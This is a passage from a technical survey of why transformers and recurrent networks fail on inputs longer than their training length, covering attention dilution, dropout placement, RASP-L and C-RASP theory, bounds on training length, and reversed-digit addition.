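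A small amount of sharpening can have a large effect. Hu and colleagues took their full-attention model with HoPE, which at 32K could still find a single planted item in most cases but rarely the right one among several, and multiplied its queries by

1 + 0.1 ln(p / 8,192)

at every position p beyond the training window. At 32K this increases the scores by at most 14%. Yet accuracy at finding the right item among several rose from 4% to 97%, without any retraining. Following a chain of variable assignments improved only from 5% to 18%. At 128K the two scores were 48% and 6%, so dilution explains much of the failure at retrieval but little of the failure at following chains.

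Attention can also stay concentrated on the wrong text. Native Sparse Attention, one of the architectures that failed early in the same study, attends to a fixed number of chunks, and its attention spread out only slightly more at 64K than at 8K. But it chose chunks less accurately. The chunk with the planted item ranked first in at least one layer in 29% of cases at 8K and in 10% at 64K. For HiLS, which kept retrieving items at much greater lengths, the figures were 97% and 98%.

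### Overfitting to the training length

In the SmolLM3 experiment, dropout alone raised retrieval at 8,000 tokens from 0% to 100% among modified copies with the same architecture, encoding and training texts, so something in the training process must affect extrapolation. To see how the failure develops, Vasylenko and colleagues (October 2026) trained models of 400 million parameters from scratch on texts of 2,048 tokens. Half of the attention heads used ALiBi and half used no encoding, a combination that had done well in the sparse-attention experiments. Training took about 80,000 steps and 40 billion tokens.

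The researchers tested saved versions of the models at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens on RULER, a collection of synthetic long-text tasks that includes retrieval. One group of models used weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. In the best of that group's three runs, performance on inputs longer than the training window peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 steps, then fell for more than half of training. By the end, the performance of the models with weight decay collapsed on inputs only twice as long as the training window.

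The best run without weight decay peaked at 44,000 steps, with a RULER score 55% higher, but by the end it had lost almost half of that. Longer training hurt extrapolation with and without weight decay, and weight decay made the decline start sooner. The earlier decline is surprising because developers use weight decay to prevent overfitting.

One possible reason is dilution. Veličković and colleagues proved that a head can have a wide range of scores only if its query and key matrices are large enough, and weight decay shrinks those matrices. Dilution can't be the only reason if weight decay also hurts networks without softmax attention, and there is some evidence below that it does.

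The decline resembles that of Hu and colleagues' NoPE model, whose accuracy kept rising inside the window while collapsing at 128K. A developer who tested only at the training length would have missed the collapse, which is a reason to test saved checkpoints on longer inputs too.

Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints can recover some of the lost ability. Vasylenko and colleagues averaged ten checkpoints of SmolLM3 and limited some of its layers to nearby tokens, which raised retrieval at 8,000 tokens from 0% to 41% without further training. With twenty checkpoints, retrieval reached 66%, but the average RULER score inside the window dropped from 83% to 62%.

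### Why the placement of dropout matters

Dropout sets each entry of a vector to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p, so the expected value of each entry stays the same. Most implementations apply it to the output of an attention or feed-forward layer, before adding that output to the vector that runs through the network. The next layer then divides the sum by its root mean square.

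Dropout preserves the average but increases the size, because the enlarged entries add more to the sum of squares than the missing ones take away. During training, the normalization therefore divides by too large a number, and the average input to the next layer shrinks by a factor of

1 / √(1 + κp / (1 − p))

where κ is the mean square of the layer's output divided by that of the whole vector. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the average is 9% smaller in training than in use, when dropout is off. Vasylenko and colleagues argue that this mismatch harms extrapolation.

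The proposed solution is to apply dropout after the normalization, just before the next matrix multiplication. This keeps the average correct but still adds variance. A second version, called VPAD, also rescales and shifts the entries to correct most of the added variance.

The placement of dropout made a large difference in SmolLM3. With p = 0.3, the usual placement gave 82% on retrieval at 8,000 tokens, 6% at 16,000 and almost nothing beyond. Dropout after the normalization gave 100% at every length up to 256,000, which is 64 times the training length, and VPAD gave 99% at that length. Lowering p to 0.1 reduced the score for dropout after the normalization to 75% at 16,000 tokens and 0% at 256,000.

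The mismatch may not be the only reason for this gap. The usual placement masks only the newest layer's output, while the new one masks the entire vector, so the same p probably disturbs the model more in the new placement. But VPAD also beat plain dropout in the 400-million-parameter models, scoring around 50% on retrieval at 8,000 tokens against less than 30%. This supports the researchers' explanation, because the two versions mask the same vector and differ only in the correction.

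In earlier experiments on integer addition, a dropout rate of 0.2 severely damaged extrapolation. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to the usual placement of dropout, but they did not repeat the addition experiments with the new placement.

If dilution and overfitting are separate problems, treating both should work better than treating only one. The researchers tested this on softmax and ASEntmax models with a 2,048-token window, using VPAD as the form of dropout. The models' average RULER scores, in percent, are below.

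| Model | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, weight decay | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, dropout | 44 | 35 | 12 | 5 |
| ASEntmax, weight decay | 44 | 21 | 5 | 3 |
| ASEntmax, dropout | 48 | 37 | 22 | 14 |

The combination did best at every length. It still lost more than half of its score by four times the training window.

### Harder tests than retrieval

SmolLM3's perfect retrieval at 64 times the training length also overstates the benefit of dropout. On the full RULER set, the VPAD version with p = 0.3 did only slightly better than plain dropout, and its score fell from 78% at 4,000 tokens to 27% at 32,000. Copies trained without dropout failed at 8,000 tokens with or without weight decay.

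Results on more realistic tasks were mixed. The VPAD model scored 40% at 8,000 tokens and 31% at 32,000 when answering questions from retrieved passages, and stayed below 19% on questions about long documents. It did best at learning a task from many examples in the prompt, scoring 58% at 8,000 tokens and 62% at 32,000. The version with weight decay and no dropout scored almost zero on retrieved passages and on learning from examples, and between 6% and 7% on long documents. Dropout also lowered scores on short inputs, where VPAD reduced the average on standard benchmarks from 68.8% to 67.2%.

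Length-dependent scaling also helped here. Vasylenko and colleagues trained another version on 8,000-token texts with VPAD and the scaling from ASEntmax. Its score at learning from examples rose from 63% at 8,000 tokens to 76% at 512,000, while the version without scaling reached 68%. The released SmolLM3 had about 100 billion tokens of additional training instead of 1.5 billion, and it did better at moderate lengths. With YaRN, it scored 83% at 128,000 tokens but 57% at 512,000.

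### The same decline in recurrent networks

Linear recurrent networks such as Mamba2 also fail on long inputs, even though they use neither softmax attention nor a positional encoding. They process text one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. Buitrago and Gu found in 2025 that these networks also extrapolate worse after longer training. They attributed this to memory states on long inputs that differ from those in training.

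Dropout helps these networks too. Vasylenko and colleagues further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba2 model on 2,048-token texts. Without dropout, it retrieved a planted item every time at 8,000 tokens and never at 16,000. With dropout after the normalization, it succeeded every time at 16,000 and 23% of the time at 32,000, or 45% with VPAD.

The evidence on weight decay is weaker. Small Mamba2 models that learned to copy strings of 50 to 100 characters copied 33% of 150-character strings correctly with weight decay, 43% without it and 69% with VPAD. The scores varied by 14 to 22 points between seeds, so the 10-point difference between using and not using weight decay could easily be chance.

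Architecture alone therefore can't explain why models fail past their training length. The same architecture can fail or succeed depending on how it was trained, and two very different architectures show the same decline. But architecture still matters, and all of the SmolLM3 copies that extrapolated also limited their RoPE layers to nearby tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that dropout would be enough without that limit.

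Comparisons between architectures also become harder to interpret because the result can depend on when training stops. If Hu and colleagues had stopped after 10,000 steps, their NoPE model would have looked much better at 128K.

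## Which algorithmic tasks extrapolate, and why those?

How far a transformer extrapolates also depends on the task. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on seven simple tasks and scored the answers by exact match. The models learned a vector for each position. To train all of these vectors, the researchers packed several examples into each training input and shifted the input by a random amount.

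| Task | Example | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2 5 → 2 3 4 5 | Near-perfect at 100 after training up to 50 |
| Most common item | a b b c b → b | Median of 50% at 60 after training up to 10 |
| Copying distinct tokens | a c d b → a c d b | Perfect at 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sorting | 4 12 3 7 → 3 4 7 12 | Strong at 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copying with two symbols | a b a a → a b a a | Failure |
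| Parity | 1 0 0 1 0 → even | No better than guessing with 5 extra tokens |
| Addition | 54 + 37 → 91 | No better than guessing with 5 extra tokens |

The 50% for the most common item is well above what random guessing would give, because the items came from an alphabet of 52 symbols. The counting result is slightly weaker than it looks, because the test contained longer runs but no new numbers. The training sequences could already start and end anywhere between 0 and 155.

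Human intuition about difficulty doesn't predict these results. Parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is odd or even, seems no harder than sorting, and copying extrapolates in some cases but not others. When all tokens are distinct, a model that has just written "d" can find the "d" in the original and copy the token after it. Researchers call this lookup an induction head, and even simple transformers learn it reliably. With only two symbols, about half the tokens in the original match the one just written, so the model has to track its exact position instead.

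### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues proposed that transformers extrapolate on a task if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. RASP-L is a small language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Each line processes the whole sequence at once, either changing every token separately or letting every position gather information from earlier positions that meet some condition. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

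RASP-L is a restricted form of RASP, an older language that includes programs a transformer could run but would struggle to learn. In RASP-L, all numbers are small integers, and a program can do little with positions except compare them and step to the next or previous one. For example, it can't halve a position to find the middle of the input. Zhou and colleagues expect that position vectors trained to support such arithmetic up to length 20 would not support it at length 50.

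The counting task has a short program:

1. Find the latest start marker and read the two numbers after it, a and b.
2. Read the last token, x.
3. If x is the marker that ends the prompt, output a. If x equals b, stop. Otherwise, output x + 1.

None of these steps depends on how many numbers the model has to write, so the same program works for a run of five and a run of a hundred.

The conjecture has three conditions. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at all lengths, the solution must have a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits them. The suggested reason is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. If so, when two rules agree on all the training examples, the model would tend to learn the one with the shorter program. This is consistent with another result from the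 counting task, where models trained on sequences of a single length did not extrapolate at all, since a rule like "stop after 50 numbers" fits such data as well as the correct rule.

The seven tasks alone are weak evidence, because earlier studies had already found that transformers fail on parity and addition. Better evidence comes from changing the tasks. Parity with written intermediate steps and addition with position markers both have RASP-L programs, and transformers began to extrapolate on both. For the task of finding the most common item, the researchers designed intermediate steps that look natural to people but have no short program, which made the results worse.

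### How short is short?

The conjecture sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, and several lines can sometimes fit into one layer, so the number of lines is only a rough measure of difficulty. For example, ordinary addition with position markers has a RASP-L program, but it is much longer than the one for addition with the digits reversed. Models trained on this version failed on sums with long carries until the researchers changed the mix of training examples. Because no limit was set in advance, the conjecture could have fit either success or failure.

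RASP-L also leaves out some things that transformers do well, such as numerical methods for linear regression. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture does not predict how far a model will extrapolate.

A more basic doubt is whether training would find the short program at all. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, think that a small enough transformer might find it by chance. In a large network with random initial weights, they expect a chaotic mixture of many computations, at least until one of them starts to improve the results. They therefore don't expect tasks with short programs to be easy to learn in general. They did not test this, but two of them, Samy Bengio and Omid Saremi, also co-wrote the RASP-L paper.

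### Programs that count

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* replaces RASP-L with C-RASP, a language simple enough that researchers can often prove that no C-RASP program solves a given task. At each position, a C-RASP program can check which symbol is there, count the positions so far that meet a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare them. It can also combine conditions with "and" and "not". The program's answer is its result at the last position.

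The simplest useful program decides whether a string has more a's than b's:

#a − #b > 0

where #a is the number of a's so far. For abaab the difference is 3 − 2 = 1, so the answer is yes. A transformer can do this with one head that attends equally to all n tokens. If a has the value 1 and b has the value −1, the head outputs (#a − #b)/n, which has the right sign at every length.

However, the output does shrink, and with 501 a's and 500 b's it is only about 0.001. The theory assumes that the next part of the network can determine its sign exactly. Real networks only approximate this, so they could still give the wrong answer on a very long string with nearly equal numbers of a's and b's.

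*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* gives a program that checks whether brackets match and are nested at most four deep. An equivalent version is:

1. D = #( − #)
2. V = the number of positions so far where D < 0 or D > 4
3. Answer yes if V = 0 and D = 0.

D is the current nesting depth. In `(())()`, D takes the values 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, so the string passes. In `())(`, it takes the values 1, 0, −1, 0. This string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but it fails because D is negative at the third position, which sets V to 1. Five opening brackets followed by five closing ones also fail, because D reaches 5.

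V counts positions that satisfy a condition on another count, so the program needs two rounds of counting. The trained models in *A Formal Framework* solved a version of this task with a single layer, probably because they only had to list the symbols that could come next, which depend only on D in a valid string.

Programs can also use periodic information about position, such as whether a position is even, and local information, such as which symbol comes directly before. An induction head needs local information to find the token that follows a match. Programs that use neither kind should also work for models without a positional encoding (NoPE), so the theory makes separate predictions for models with and without one.

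### Why parity has no program

The proof starts with strings that contain only 1s and programs that use no information about position. In a string of n 1s, #1 is n, so any comparison of simple counts has the form αn + β > 0, which stays true or stays false once n is large enough. From then on, a count of the positions where the comparison holds either grows by one with each symbol or stays constant. The same argument therefore applies to comparisons of these second-round counts, and to any further rounds. Past some length, the program must give the same answer for every string of 1s, but the right answer keeps alternating between odd and even.

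Periodic information solves this special case, because a string of only 1s has an odd number of them exactly when its last position is odd, but it doesn't solve the general case. We can surround each 1 with a fixed number of 0s so that all the 1s fall at the same point in every period the program uses and are too far apart for local information to connect them. Positional information then can't distinguish one 1 from another, so the first argument applies again.

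A C-RASP program can still solve parity up to a fixed length by listing the odd numbers. For example, "#1 is 1, or 3, or 5, … or 19" implements the earlier rule "odd and at most 20", which fits all strings of up to 20 symbols. No C-RASP program computes parity at every length, so a model that favours C-RASP programs would learn the wrong rule.

Copying with repeated symbols fails for a different reason. In the idealised transformers that the theory covers, attention can depend on position only in periodic or local ways, and otherwise has to select tokens by their content. The output on the second half of an input therefore depends on the first half only through a few totals, which fit into C · log N bits, where N is the length of each half and C is fixed for a given transformer. But a random string of N bits contains N bits of information. When N grows from 1,000 to a million, C · log N only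 doubles, so copying must fail eventually whatever the value of C. Addition fails too, because adding zero to a number amounts to copying it.

### What an ideal learner would choose

The main theorem of *A Formal Framework* connects these programs to learning, though not to learning by ordinary training. Its idealised learner receives the correct output for every possible input of up to n/2 tokens. It then chooses a transformer with a window of n tokens that gets all of them right. Many transformers do, so the learner picks one with nearly the lowest complexity score. This score, the regulariser, adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the bits used to store each parameter, several measures of the size of the weights, and the penalty

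Σⱼ s(1, j)²

summed over all layers and heads. Here s(1, j) is the part of the attention score between positions 1 and j that comes from their position vectors alone. The theory requires this part to depend only on distance, so comparing every position with position 1 covers all distances.

Inputs of up to n/2 tokens contain no pairs of tokens further apart than that, so without the penalty, a transformer could have any attention pattern at greater distances and still fit the data perfectly. The penalty pushes position-based attention at those distances towards zero. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, but in a wide network, randomly chosen position vectors tend to give small values of s anyway.

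The rest of the score limits the number of candidates. Infinitely many transformers can score below a given limit, because the score ignores network width, but they implement only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, every remaining algorithm is correct at all lengths. The theorem guarantees that this happens for every task with a C-RASP program, including programs that use periodic and local information.

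The guarantee holds only "in the limit". It means that some sufficient training length exists, but it doesn't specify that length, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no general method can compute one for all C-RASP programs. The learner also needs far more data than real training provides. There are over two quadrillion binary strings of up to 50 symbols, while a typical training run in *A Formal Framework* used at most 1.9 million examples.

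The theorem's other assumptions also differ from practice. It assumes that the learner fits its data perfectly and finds nearly the best score, but ordinary training guarantees neither. It also assumes Chiang and Cholak's logarithmic scaling of attention scores, which protects against dilution. The theorem covers learned absolute positions and NoPE but not RoPE.

The theorem is weaker about failure. When these idealised transformers cannot perform a task, the learner might still extrapolate from n/2 to n. The paper proves only that the learner fails for some choices of training and test lengths, which may be much further apart.

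### How well the theory sorts tasks

*A Formal Framework* tested the predictions on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finite memory can recognise. The models trained on inputs of length up to 50, and the main test used lengths from 101 to 150. The researchers found C-RASP programs for five of the tasks and 13 of the languages, and proved that the remaining three tasks and four languages have none. The models extrapolated on the tasks and languages that have a program and failed on the rest.

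Some of the correct predictions are surprising. The models extrapolated on brackets nested up to twelve deep, but not on a task that needs only one bit of memory. That task is to tell whether the last symbol other than 2 in a string of 0s, 1s and 2s is a 0. A C-RASP program can count symbols or look back a fixed distance, but it can't find the most recent 0 or 1 when any number of 2s may follow it. LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, do well on all 17 languages.

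The theory also predicted that the position encoding would matter. Copying distinct tokens requires local information, and the models extrapolated on it with absolute positions but not with NoPE. Standard complexity measures predicted extrapolation less well than C-RASP. For example, AC⁰, a class of problems that very shallow circuits can solve, includes addition but not majority, even though transformers do better on majority.

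This near-perfect sorting overstates how reliably a typical model extrapolates. For each task, the researchers tried models of different sizes and, among those with perfect accuracy in training, kept the one that did best on lengths 51 to 100. They did this because models that were perfect at the trained lengths could still differ on longer inputs. The successes therefore show only that some model extrapolates on each of those tasks. The same selection makes the failures more convincing, since even the best model could not extrapolate on tasks without a program.

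The seven failures fall into only three or four separate kinds, several of which researchers knew about before the theory existed. Parity and three of the languages all depend on whether some count is odd or divisible by three, and addition includes copying as a special case.

The successful results also cover only inputs up to three times the training length. Sorting has a C-RASP program, yet extrapolation failed at eight times the training length in the sparse-attention experiments of Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues. Having a program makes extrapolation possible, but dilution and overfitting can still prevent it.

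### What training finds

A transformer may be able to compute a function but fail to learn it in training. Abbe and colleagues demonstrate this with a task whose input lists the connections between 2n points. The points form either one ring or two rings of n points each, and the model has to decide whether two marked points are on the same ring. Even with n = 7 (14 points), a model with ten million parameters failed to learn the task in 100,000 training steps.

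When the training data also included easier examples, with n from 2 to 6, the model began to beat guessing on n = 7 within 30,000 steps, so it was not too small. The obstacle was that any n − 1 connections look the same whether there is one ring or two. Until the model combines at least n connections, it does no better than guessing, so training has no partial success to build on.

The researchers define the globality degree of a task as the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with how often each token occurs, give useful information about the answer. They conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if this number stays constant as the input grows. They prove that training fails on a variant of the ring task under certain technical assumptions.

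Parity of a whole string has a low globality degree, because the number of 1s determines the answer. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect that a suitable transformer can learn it. In a string of n symbols, the average of the inputs has only n + 1 possible values, and the model could memorise the right answer for each. This doesn't contradict the C-RASP result, because a model that has memorised the 21 answers for strings of 20 symbols has learned parity only at that length and has not memorised an answer for a string with thirty 1s.

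A transformer can compute parity up to any fixed length. The ideal learner can fit it too, but its solutions must become more complex as the training inputs grow longer. Ordinary training may find a solution for the trained lengths, but in the experiments that solution did no better than guessing on longer strings. Globality helps predict whether training will find a solution, and C-RASP helps predict whether that solution will work on longer inputs.

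### Simplicity measured by polynomial degree

A competing theory measures a function's simplicity by its polynomial degree, without reference to the transformer. Abbe, Bengio, Lotfi and Rizk proposed in 2023 that trained networks learn the lowest-degree function that fits their data. The degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term, so x₁ + x₂ has degree 1 and x₁x₂x₃ has degree 3.

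Zhou and colleagues tested this on a task with 20 bits, where the answer is 1 if all bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. In training, half of the strings were all 1s and the rest had a single 0 among the first 15 bits. The last five bits were always 1. The correct rule multiplies all 20 bits and so has degree 20, but

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₅ − 14

gives the right answer on every training string and has degree 1. At test time, the single 0 was always among the last five bits. The low-degree formula ignores these bits, so it would answer 1 every time and be right only on the half of the strings that were all 1s.

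The transformer scored 100%. The correct rule takes one line in RASP-L, because a single attention layer can detect a 0 anywhere in the string. Ignoring the last five positions would complicate the rule without improving the fit. Feed-forward networks without attention did not produce the same result, so what counts as simple seems to depend on the architecture.

This counterexample covers a single task with strings of one length, so it tests unfamiliar inputs but not longer ones. Zhou and colleagues also point out that neither theory is meant to apply everywhere. But polynomial degree has a more basic disadvantage for length extrapolation, because it describes functions with a fixed number of inputs. The rule "all bits are 1" has degree 20 for 20 bits and degree 50 for 50 bits, while the one-line program for it stays the same.

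## How long must the training examples be?

The ideal learner in the C-RASP theorem extrapolates once its training inputs are long enough, but the theorem doesn't give that length. Later work has tried to calculate it, with answers ranging from a few symbols to lengths that no formula can bound.

### Telling two rules apart

Even a very short program can require very long training examples. For instance, the rules "at least k a's" and "at least k + 1 a's" give different answers only on strings with exactly k a's, which have at least k symbols. If k is close to a million, a program can store it in 20 bits, but only strings of about a million symbols or more can distinguish the two rules.

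*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* defines the length complexity of a class of rules, for a given size c, as the smallest n such that any two different rules of size at most c disagree on some string of at most n symbols. If the training strings are all shorter than n, no learner can succeed on every such rule, because at least two of the rules agree on all of those strings. If the training set contains every string of up to n symbols, a learner that picks the simplest rule that fits will always succeed, because any other rule at least as simple as the true one gets at least one of those strings wrong.

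The required length also depends on how we measure simplicity. A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of its c states it is in. Training strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to learn such an automaton. Parity takes two states, so a learner that prefers small automata could learn it from strings of at most two symbols. It would choose parity over the misleading rule "odd and at most 20" because that rule takes 21 states. For a learner that prefers short C-RASP programs, no length is enough to learn parity.

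For C-RASP with one layer, the paper studies rules of the form

a · #1 − b · n − d > 0

where #1 is the number of 1s, n is the length of the string, and a, b and d are whole numbers no larger than T in size. The required length grows at most with the square of T. "More than half are 1s" is 2 · #1 − n > 0, so T is only 2. "More than 51% are 1s" is 100 · #1 − 51 · n > 0, so T is 100. These two rules agree on every string of up to 50 symbols and first disagree at 51, on strings with twenty-six 1s.

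The paper also covers some two-layer programs in which K heads each check whether the share of 1s so far exceeds some fraction, and the second layer weighs how often each check succeeded. For these programs, the bound on training length is T raised to a power proportional to K. The researchers suspect, but have not proved, that some rules need a length of about T^K, which is a million for T = 10 and K = 6.

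### When a short input can stand in for a long one

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) analyze transformers directly in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. If a head attends equally to a set of tokens, 30% of which are a's, its output depends on that percentage and not on the number of tokens. A string of 100 tokens can therefore produce the same output as one of a million. Suppose a trained model and an ideal transformer that computes the right answer each give nearly the same output on the short string as on the long one. If their outputs nearly match on the short string, they must also nearly match on the long one.

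For one layer, the training length this argument requires grows with the size of the vocabulary, the size of the weights, the period of any repeating position signal and the accuracy we want. It must also be at least 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one. At that length, rounding removes all the weight on lower-scoring tokens. With 16 bits, this is 65,536 tokens for a gap of 1 and over four billion for a gap of 0.5. Attention can put all its weight on the highest-scoring tokens on much shorter inputs, so 2^(p/γ) may be far more than is needed.

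With two layers, it is not enough for the short string to match the long one's proportion of each token, because the order of nearby tokens can matter. The proof therefore builds the short string from whole stretches of the long one. The required training length grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

Izzo and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks such as averaging every p-th token, or predicting the next token from what followed earlier occurrences of the last few tokens. As the test inputs grew, the error levelled off, at a lower level when the training inputs were longer and at a higher level when the task was more complex. These results concern approximate answers, and a small steady error can still flip a yes-or-no answer in a close case. The guarantee for average error also assumes that long inputs resemble short ones. If some tokens appear only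 in long inputs, no amount of training on short inputs is enough.

### A length that nobody can compute

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no computable function bounds the length complexity of C-RASP programs with two rounds of counting. Some finite length is enough for each program size, but the length needed grows with program size faster than any function a computer could calculate.

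The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a procedure to decide whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have proved that no such procedure exists. The paper shows how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution, and none otherwise:

1. Break the equation into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z or x · y = z.
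2. Represent the value of each variable by the number of times its letter occurs. Addition then becomes a comparison of counts, #x + #y = #z.
3. For multiplication, write the x's, followed by one block of z's for each y. Every block must have as many z's as there are x's.
4. Join the strings for all the steps with separators, and check that each letter occurs equally often in every step that uses it.

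Multiplication is the hard part, because C-RASP counts from the start of the string and can't begin again at each block. The solution is to follow each block with a copy in different letters, here capitals. For 2 · 3 = 6, the string is

xx zzy ZZY zzy ZZY zzy ZZY

with spaces added for legibility. At every y, the z's so far must outnumber the Z's by the number of x's. At every Y, the two must be equal. These checks use only running totals, but together they force every block to have exactly two z's.

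If we could compute a bound on the length complexity, we could run this program on every string up to that length. If it accepted none of them, it would be equivalent to a program that always answers "no", and the equation would have no solution. That would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can do, so we can't compute such a bound.

This doesn't contradict the earlier two-layer results, because both exclude such programs. The two-layer programs in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* compare shares and have no constant terms, so they can't even check that brackets are nested at most four deep. Izzo and colleagues assume that a small change in a layer's input causes only a small change in its output, but checking that two large counts are exactly equal seems to require a sudden jump in the output.

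Length complexity does have a computable bound, exponential in the size of the model, for transformers that also round their attention weights to a fixed number of bits. These transformers can count only up to some limit and can't compare two counts that grow indefinitely. Rules like "exactly k a's" show that the bound can't be improved much, since the shortest string such a rule accepts is exponentially long in the number of bits needed to write k.

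Neither theory quite matches what real transformers learn. The fixed-precision result looks more relevant because real models run at fixed precision, but its theory excludes deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, a task on which trained transformers extrapolate well.

### A few long strings or many short ones

The length of the examples also affects how many the learner might need. The number of strings of up to a million a's and b's has over 300,000 digits. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that, for fixed-precision transformers and one-layer C-RASP, the learner needs only the strings with a short description, such as "a million a's, then one b". The number of these strings is exponential in the size of the program, while the earlier bound was doubly exponential.

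This helps explain a case that seems to conflict with the C-RASP theory. The rule "an even number of a's, and at most 2k of them" has a C-RASP program for every k, so transformers should extrapolate on it, but in experiments they fail even at moderate k. The program has to list all the even numbers up to 2k, so its size grows with k and the bound on the number of examples grows exponentially. For the rule "more than k a's", the program only has to store k, and the bound grows no faster than a fixed power of k. Zetzsche and colleagues found that transformers extrapolated almost perfectly on this second rule but failed on the first. The exponential bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the first rule needs that many examples.

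*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, from October 2026, combines the number and length of the examples in one formula. It covers fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. The proof describes the difference between the trained model and the correct one as an automaton that never returns to a state it has left and changes state at most C times. With an alphabet of s symbols, each random symbol changes the automaton's state with probability at least 1/s until it reaches a final state. A training string that brings it to a final state shows everything that could matter on longer inputs.

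For N training strings of length K, the formula bounds the error at every greater length by a constant divided by N · a, where a is the probability of at least C successes in K tries. The table gives values for two symbols and C = 10.

| String length | Share of strings sure to reach the end | Symbols needed per such string |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 10,240 |
| 15 | 15% | 99 |
| 20 | 59% | 34 |
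| 40 | 99.97% | 40 |

The formula gives no guarantee for training strings shorter than length 10, however many there are. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 cuts the total amount of training text needed by a factor of 300. Doubling it again to 40 doesn't reduce the total further.

The researchers tested this with ordinary gradient training. In one task, the model had to report whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared yet. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, while a random string of 50 does so about 60% of the time. The test strings were five times as long as the training strings. When the training strings were longer, the model needed far fewer of them, and for the same total amount of text, a few long strings could work better than many short ones. The same was true when models had to count alternating blocks of letters or list which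 letters had followed the current one.

Tasks with more letters or blocks needed longer examples, and more of them, as the theory predicts. The size of the trained model mattered much less than the theory allows for. The researchers kept only runs with perfect training accuracy, so the results don't show how often training reaches it. The bounds also contain constants too large to give a realistic number of examples for any particular model.

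Older experiments on addition show a similar effect of length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* cites a 2021 study in which Nogueira and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters on 15-digit sums. None could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30 digits allowed some extrapolation to 60. Beyond a certain amount, more data made little difference.

### From worst cases to trained models

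Length complexity depends on the pair of rules in a class that is hardest to tell apart. The uncomputability proof needs programs that encode arbitrary equations, and it doesn't make a simple task such as sorting harder. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* suggests that trained transformers eventually fail as inputs grow partly because they need extremely long training strings. For tasks with short programs and small constants, diluted attention and overfitting to the training length seem more likely causes.

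Gradient descent can also succeed with examples shorter than the length complexity. The theorems imply that any learner will fail on some rule in the class, but a learner that happens to favour the right rule can find it before the data rule out the others. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) reports that four small transformers all reached 100% on training inputs of up to 12 tokens. The three narrowest were close to chance by length 50, but the widest, with 166,000 parameters, was still perfect at 1,000. Training length can't explain the difference, because it was the same for all four. The bounds also get worse as the trained model gets larger, but here only the largest model extrapolated.

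Even long enough training examples don't guarantee extrapolation under gradient descent. Vasylenko and colleagues kept the training length fixed, and their models still got worse at extrapolating as training went on.

Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, offer one reason why training might miss a rule that the model can express. For single-layer transformers with logarithmically scaled attention, they calculated the share of parameter settings, within fixed limits, that solve a task perfectly at length n. For reporting the first symbol, this share stays constant as n grows. It shrinks like 1/(n log n) for deciding which of two symbols is in the majority, and like 1/n³ for reporting the symbol at a requested position. After training on lengths up to 51, average accuracy on these three tasks at about ten times that length was 100%, 83%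 and 60% respectively, where guessing gives 50%.

In the last task, attention must peak at the requested position k, and small errors in the parameters get multiplied by k and k². Parameter settings that work at length 510 are therefore about a thousand times rarer than those that work at length 51, and training on short strings doesn't require that much precision. When Zhu and Chiang changed the model so that the k² error no longer grew with length, the share of settings that work at length n shrank only like 1/n, and accuracy rose to 85%.

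The share of working settings doesn't always predict the result, though. Adding a wave-based positional encoding to the majority task made the share shrink much faster, like 1/(n³ log n), but accuracy was 88%, slightly higher than without the encoding.

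## How do data format and training mix change the range on arithmetic?

Addition has no C-RASP program, and ordinary transformers fail on sums only slightly longer than those they trained on. But small transformers have added numbers several times longer than those in training after researchers changed how they wrote the sums, how they numbered the digits, or what else the model trained on.

### Why the answer is easier to write backwards

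A language model writes from left to right, so when it adds 653 and 49 to get 702, it has to produce the 7 first. But the 7 depends on every column. If the second number were 46, the answer would be 699. When two 50-digit numbers are added, the first digit of the answer can depend on all 100 input digits.

The answer to 653 + 49 is 702, or 207 written backwards. The model starts with the units, 3 + 9 = 12, and writes 2. The tens are 5 + 4 plus the carry, which makes 10, so it writes 0. Then 6 plus the carry gives 7. The model never writes the carries down, but it can work each one out from the previous column. In the tens column, 5 + 4 = 9 but the written digit is 0, so the column must have received a carry and passed one on. Each new digit therefore depends on at most five tokens, however long the sum is: the two digits in its own column, the two in the previous column, and the last digit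 written.

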